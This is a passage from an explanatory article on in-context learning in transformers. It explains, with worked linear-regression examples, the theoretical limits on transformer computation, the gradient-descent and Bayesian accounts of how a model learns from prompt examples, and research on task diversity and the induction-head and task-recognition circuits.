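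Accuracy also fell as the test questions became less like the examples in the prompt, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Naim found a similar failure when the whole prompt was unlike the models' training, whereas de Wynter varied how much the question differed from the examples in the same prompt. Garg's model had handled that kind of difference well in the test with mismatched signs.

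De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust form of it. That's a fair reading for these four models, but they date from 2023 and 2024. The study also left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expected to do better but still have trouble with unfamiliar questions. The accuracy figures aren't a good guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

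### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A theoretical result seems to imply that Garg's experiment shouldn't have worked. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* (March 2024) reports that transformers are thought to be unable to solve linear equations without writing out intermediate steps. Yet Garg's model answers without writing out any steps, and finding 20 weights from 20 examples means solving 20 linear equations.

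The result comes from *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022). A transformer processes all positions in its prompt in parallel, and its number of layers doesn't grow with the prompt. The paper proves that a transformer whose numbers have realistically limited precision can solve only problems in a class called uniform TC⁰. Roughly, these are problems that a highly parallel circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages, however large the input. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to transformers with far more precision than is practical. Quanta writes "thought to" because nobody has proved that linear equations fall outside the class. Merrill and Sabharwal's argument assumes that the class is smaller than P, the set of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. Most researchers believe this, but it remains unproved.

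Even if the assumption is true, the limit applies to a transformer that must solve every system of equations perfectly, however many unknowns the system has. Garg's model was given only systems with 20 unknowns. The equations were random, so unusually difficult ones were rare, and the model's answers were allowed to be slightly wrong, which they were. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that such problems may be easy for a transformer when the input is small, and Daniel Hsu of Columbia University told Quanta Magazine that there might be special cases "that it could handle just fine". The theory does suggest that a model of fixed size can't stay this accurate as the problem grows. Garg's results are at least compatible with that. When the researchers varied the number of inputs from 10 to 50, the error went up with more inputs and down with larger models.

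The Quanta article also warns that a proof that a transformer can in principle solve a problem doesn't mean that training will find the solution. In Garg's experiment, training did find a solution for linear functions that works at least near the training range, but the experiment didn't identify what that solution is. Other researchers have since worked out parameter settings that would make a transformer fit a linear function by a known procedure, such as gradient descent. Finding out whether trained models end up with anything like those settings requires evidence from the models themselves.

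## Gradient descent or Bayesian inference: two accounts of the learning

Two accounts of what a transformer does with the examples in its prompt have attracted the most attention. According to the first, it does something like gradient descent, improving an internal guess at the rule step by step. According to the second, it does Bayesian inference, weighing the tasks it learned in pretraining by how well each fits the examples. Linear functions are useful for comparing the two accounts because the accounts sometimes predict different numbers for them.

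### A gradient step in one attention layer

A slightly simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). To see how, take the squared error of a linear function with weights $w$ on the examples in the prompt:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(w \cdot x_i - y_i\right)^2$$

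Its gradient is $\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$. If all the weights start at zero, this is just $-\sum_i y_i x_i$, so one step of size $\eta$ changes the weights to $\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for a query $x$ is then

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

Each example contributes its output multiplied by the dot product of its input with the query. An attention head can compute the sum of these contributions because its scores are also dot products. If its parameters make each example's score $x_i \cdot x$ and the information it adds $\eta y_i$, the head outputs the prediction above. Von Oswald and colleagues simplified attention by not turning the scores into weights that add up to one, which is called linear attention.

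In the earlier example, the pairs are (1, 1) → 2 and (1, −1) → 4, and the query is (2, 1). The inputs' dot products with the query are 3 and 1, so a step of size ½ gives ½ × (2 × 3 + 4 × 1) = 5, the correct answer.

One step is enough here because the two inputs are perpendicular and equally long. If the second pair were (1, 0) → 3, which comes from the same function, one step would move the weights to some multiple of 2 × (1, 1) + 3 × (1, 0) = (5, 2). No multiple of (5, 2) equals the true weights, (3, −1), so reaching them would take more steps, which a transformer could carry out in further layers.

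### How closely trained models match

The construction shows only that suitable parameters exist, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single linear attention layer on functions with 10 inputs. Its error matched that of one gradient step with the best step size, and its parameters matched the construction after the researchers corrected for scale. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) helps explain this result by proving that a single linear attention layer can't do better than one gradient step.

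Deeper models outperformed the same number of steps of plain gradient descent, but closely matched a variant that also adjusts the inputs at each step to even out their scale in different directions. For a five-layer model, the variant needed ten tuned numbers, two per layer, and averaging the model's parameters with the constructed ones no longer preserved accuracy. The match was worse with standard attention. So the evidence that training finds this procedure gets weaker as the models become more realistic.

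Gradient descent might also explain an odd result of Garg's, that tripling the inputs hurt predictions much more than tripling the weights. In the formula for $\hat{y}$, tripling the weights triples every $y_i$, so the prediction triples, as it should. Tripling the inputs also triples every $y_i$, but it makes each dot product nine times as large, so the prediction in the two-pair example becomes 135 instead of 15. Von Oswald's single layer and true gradient descent both deteriorated quickly on larger inputs, because the step size suited only the training range. Garg's model was much deeper and used standard attention, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

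In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), which MIT News and Vice covered, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues trained a second network to extract intermediate results from the hidden layers of a standard transformer. This second network could recover the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12.

That order fits gradient descent, but also other ways of computing least squares, which need the same sum. The model's answers don't show which method it uses either. Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers with eight or more layers gave almost the same answers as least squares, but gradient descent also reaches the least-squares answers if it starts from zero and runs for long enough. One-layer models came closer to a single gradient step than to the other methods, but the match was not very close.

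### Does this apply to language models?

Like Garg's model, these transformers trained only on regression problems, so they could reduce their error only by learning a procedure for regression. A language model can reduce its error in many other ways. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, offer a result that does cover large models. In a transformer, the output of an attention layer goes into a layer of artificial neurons, which begins by multiplying it by a matrix of parameters, $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output at the query without the examples and $a'$ the output with them. Then

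$$W a' = (W + \Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives $W(a' - a)$, so adding the examples to the prompt has the same effect as leaving them out and changing $W$ by $\Delta W$. In a 10-layer transformer, the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

But the model never computes this change, which differs for every query. The equation also holds for prompts without examples, and even for untrained models, so the equation alone can't show that a model is learning anything.

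It also doesn't amount to gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues write the successive changes, as the prompt gets longer, as gradient steps. But in the June 2026 version they acknowledge that any sequence of changes can be written this way if you choose a suitable "error" for each step afterwards. For example, changing a number $w$ from 3 to 7 is a gradient step of size 1 on the function $-4w$, which doesn't measure a mistake on any example.

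They recover real gradient descent on the examples' squared error only for linear attention with specially chosen parameters, much as von Oswald had done. They also compared the implicit changes with those from training the model on the same examples, and found that the two pointed in similar directions. This is evidence of a resemblance, but it comes from another transformer trained on linear regression. For language models, the result shows that a prompt can have the same effect as a change of weights, but it doesn't show that the change follows a gradient.

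### The prompt as evidence about a hidden concept

The Bayesian account started with language. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a document usually sticks to one subject and format, so a model must work out what kind of document it is in order to predict the next word well. They call this hidden property a concept. A biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. When a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and then mentions Marie Curie, a model that has inferred the concept can continue with "Polish".

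In symbols,

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The model averages the predictions of all the concepts, weighting each by how common it was in pretraining and how well it fits the prompt. These weights can shift quickly. If each example is twice as likely under the right concept as under a rival, ten independent examples favor the right concept by a factor of 1,024.

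This is a precise version of a possibility that Brown and colleagues had raised, that examples only indicate which known task the user wants. But real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so a prompt made of separate examples looks unlike anything in pretraining. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still infers the right concept as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives more information about the concept than the unnatural joins obscure. The proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly and that the concept was part of it.

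To test the idea on real networks, they generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five artificial concepts. Each concept was a random process with its own probabilities for what comes next. Transformers trained on these documents became more accurate when prompts contained more or longer examples. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and the smallest vocabulary, a 16-layer model was right 84.7% of the time. An LSTM, an older kind of network without attention heads, reached 95.8%, so this kind of in-context learning doesn't depend on attention.

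In-context learning failed when the documents all came from one concept, and when the prompts came from concepts missing from the training data. The theory predicts the second failure, which makes it harder to use the theory to explain how Garg's models coped with unfamiliar functions.

### Where the accounts agree and where they part

For Garg's task, the two accounts give the same answer. Suppose the weights come from a bell curve centered on zero with variance $\tau^2$, and the outputs contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The Bayesian average of all possible weights is then the $w$ that minimizes

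$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w \cdot x_i\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\,\lVert w \rVert^2$$

This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. As the noise approaches zero, the penalty becomes negligible compared with any error on the examples, and it only matters for choosing the smallest weights among those that fit equally well. So the Bayesian average becomes the least-squares fit with the smallest weights.

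Gradient descent starting from zero weights reaches the same answer. With only the first pair, (1, 1) → 2, every step moves the weights along the input, so they stop at the smallest-weight fit, (1, 1). Akyürek and colleagues also tested noisy data, and the penalty that best matched their transformer's answers was always the Bayesian one. That result describes the model's answers, while gradient descent is a theory of how the model computes them, so both accounts could be right about the same model.

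The two methods' predictions differ when pretraining contains only a limited set of functions. For example, it might contain just two, with weights (1, 1) and (3, −1), equally often. Both fit the first pair. For the query (2, 1), the first function gives 3 and the second gives 5, so Bayesian inference predicts the average, 4, while the smallest-weight fit still predicts 3. The second pair, (1, −1) → 4, rules out (1, 1), and both methods then predict 5.

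The difference matters more when the prompt follows a new rule. If the true weights are (0, 2), the examples are (1, 1) → 2 and (1, −1) → −2. Least squares finds these weights and correctly predicts 2 for the query. A Bayesian model limited to the two stored functions has to treat the mismatch as noise. It settles on (1, 1), which fits the examples better than (3, −1), and predicts 3. More examples wouldn't help, because the right function isn't one of the two stored.

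### Varying the number of pretraining tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, ran this test with functions of eight inputs and slightly noisy outputs. They trained transformers on sets of functions of different sizes, up to about a million, and compared them with two ideal methods. One was the Bayesian average over exactly the functions in the training set, which gives function $w^{(i)}$ a weight proportional to

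$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

The other was ridge regression, the best method for functions drawn from the whole bell curve.

With up to about 64 training functions, the transformers behaved like the Bayesian average over those functions, doing very well on them and poorly on new ones. With more training functions, they moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new functions than the Bayesian average over the training set could. This fits Garg's finding that a model trained on 10,000 functions did nearly as well as one trained on millions.

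More training pushed a model back towards the functions it trained on only when their number was below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768. Above the threshold, more training on the same functions made the model more like ridge regression. In the standard setup, a model with 32,768 functions trained on each one about 3,900 times, so it had plenty of opportunity to memorize them. Memorizing would also have been the better strategy by the measure used in training. Raventós and colleagues also trained smaller models for four times as long, and the threshold for those models didn't move.

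Raventós and colleagues call this behavior "non-Bayesian", but ridge regression is itself Bayesian inference, with all possible weights as candidates instead of the functions in the training set. The experiment refutes the idea that a model can only choose among tasks from its pretraining. It doesn't show that the model uses gradient descent, since the researchers looked only at its answers.

### Two kinds of circuit

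Gibson, Cui and Reddy, in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Physical Review X, November 2026), looked inside models on both sides of such a threshold. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a table that gives the probability of one of ten symbols following another, and the researchers varied how many tables they used in training.

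The models developed two kinds of circuit. One, a statistical version of the induction head, finds all the earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what came next. This works for any table, whether or not it appeared in training. The other, which the paper calls a task recognition head, identifies which training table produced the sequence. It encodes each neighboring pair of symbols and averages these codes over the prompt to get a single "task vector". A later layer combines this vector with the current symbol to look up the memorized probabilities.

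To check this interpretation, Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence that came from one table and inserted it while the model was processing a sequence from another. The model then made predictions from the first table. The vector also appeared to encode how probable each training table was, given the sequence, rather than the pair frequencies. This is close to the inference that Xie and colleagues had proposed, and in this model a circuit performs it.

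Which circuit a model ended up with depended on the number of tables, and there were two thresholds. Below about 94 tables, the memorizing circuit formed first and the general one never developed. This seems to be because memorizing takes longer when there are more tables, while an induction head takes about the same time to form however many there are. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head, this threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling the model which table it was dealing with, the threshold rose about tenfold. Close to the threshold, models trained on the same tables could end up with either circuit, depending on the random numbers they started with.

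When trained on between 94 and roughly 7,000 tables, the model formed the general circuit first, but with enough training it switched to memorizing and got worse on new tables. Above 7,000, the model apparently can't store and look up all the tables, so it should keep the general solution indefinitely. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, and another estimate was about 5,000.

Neither circuit is an obvious case of gradient descent. The induction head counts and averages, which for this task is close to the best Bayesian prediction for an unknown table. The type of circuit also doesn't fully determine the strategy. A stripped-down model that could not form an induction head still made general predictions, given a large enough task vector and enough different tables. The two circuits therefore don't correspond one-to-one with the two accounts.

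Language models may contain something similar to both. Besides induction heads, they have the function vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt studied, whose output indicates a task much as a task vector does. However, Gibson and colleagues note that nobody had yet found the full circuit in a large model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models. Before tracing the circuits, Gibson and colleagues reproduced the results of *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024). That paper argues that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms and that perhaps no general claim about it holds in every setting.

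The thresholds are hard to apply to language models. Functions and tables are easy to count, but Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks or measure their variety. A language model's training text could have far more than enough variety for one kind of prompt and too little for another.
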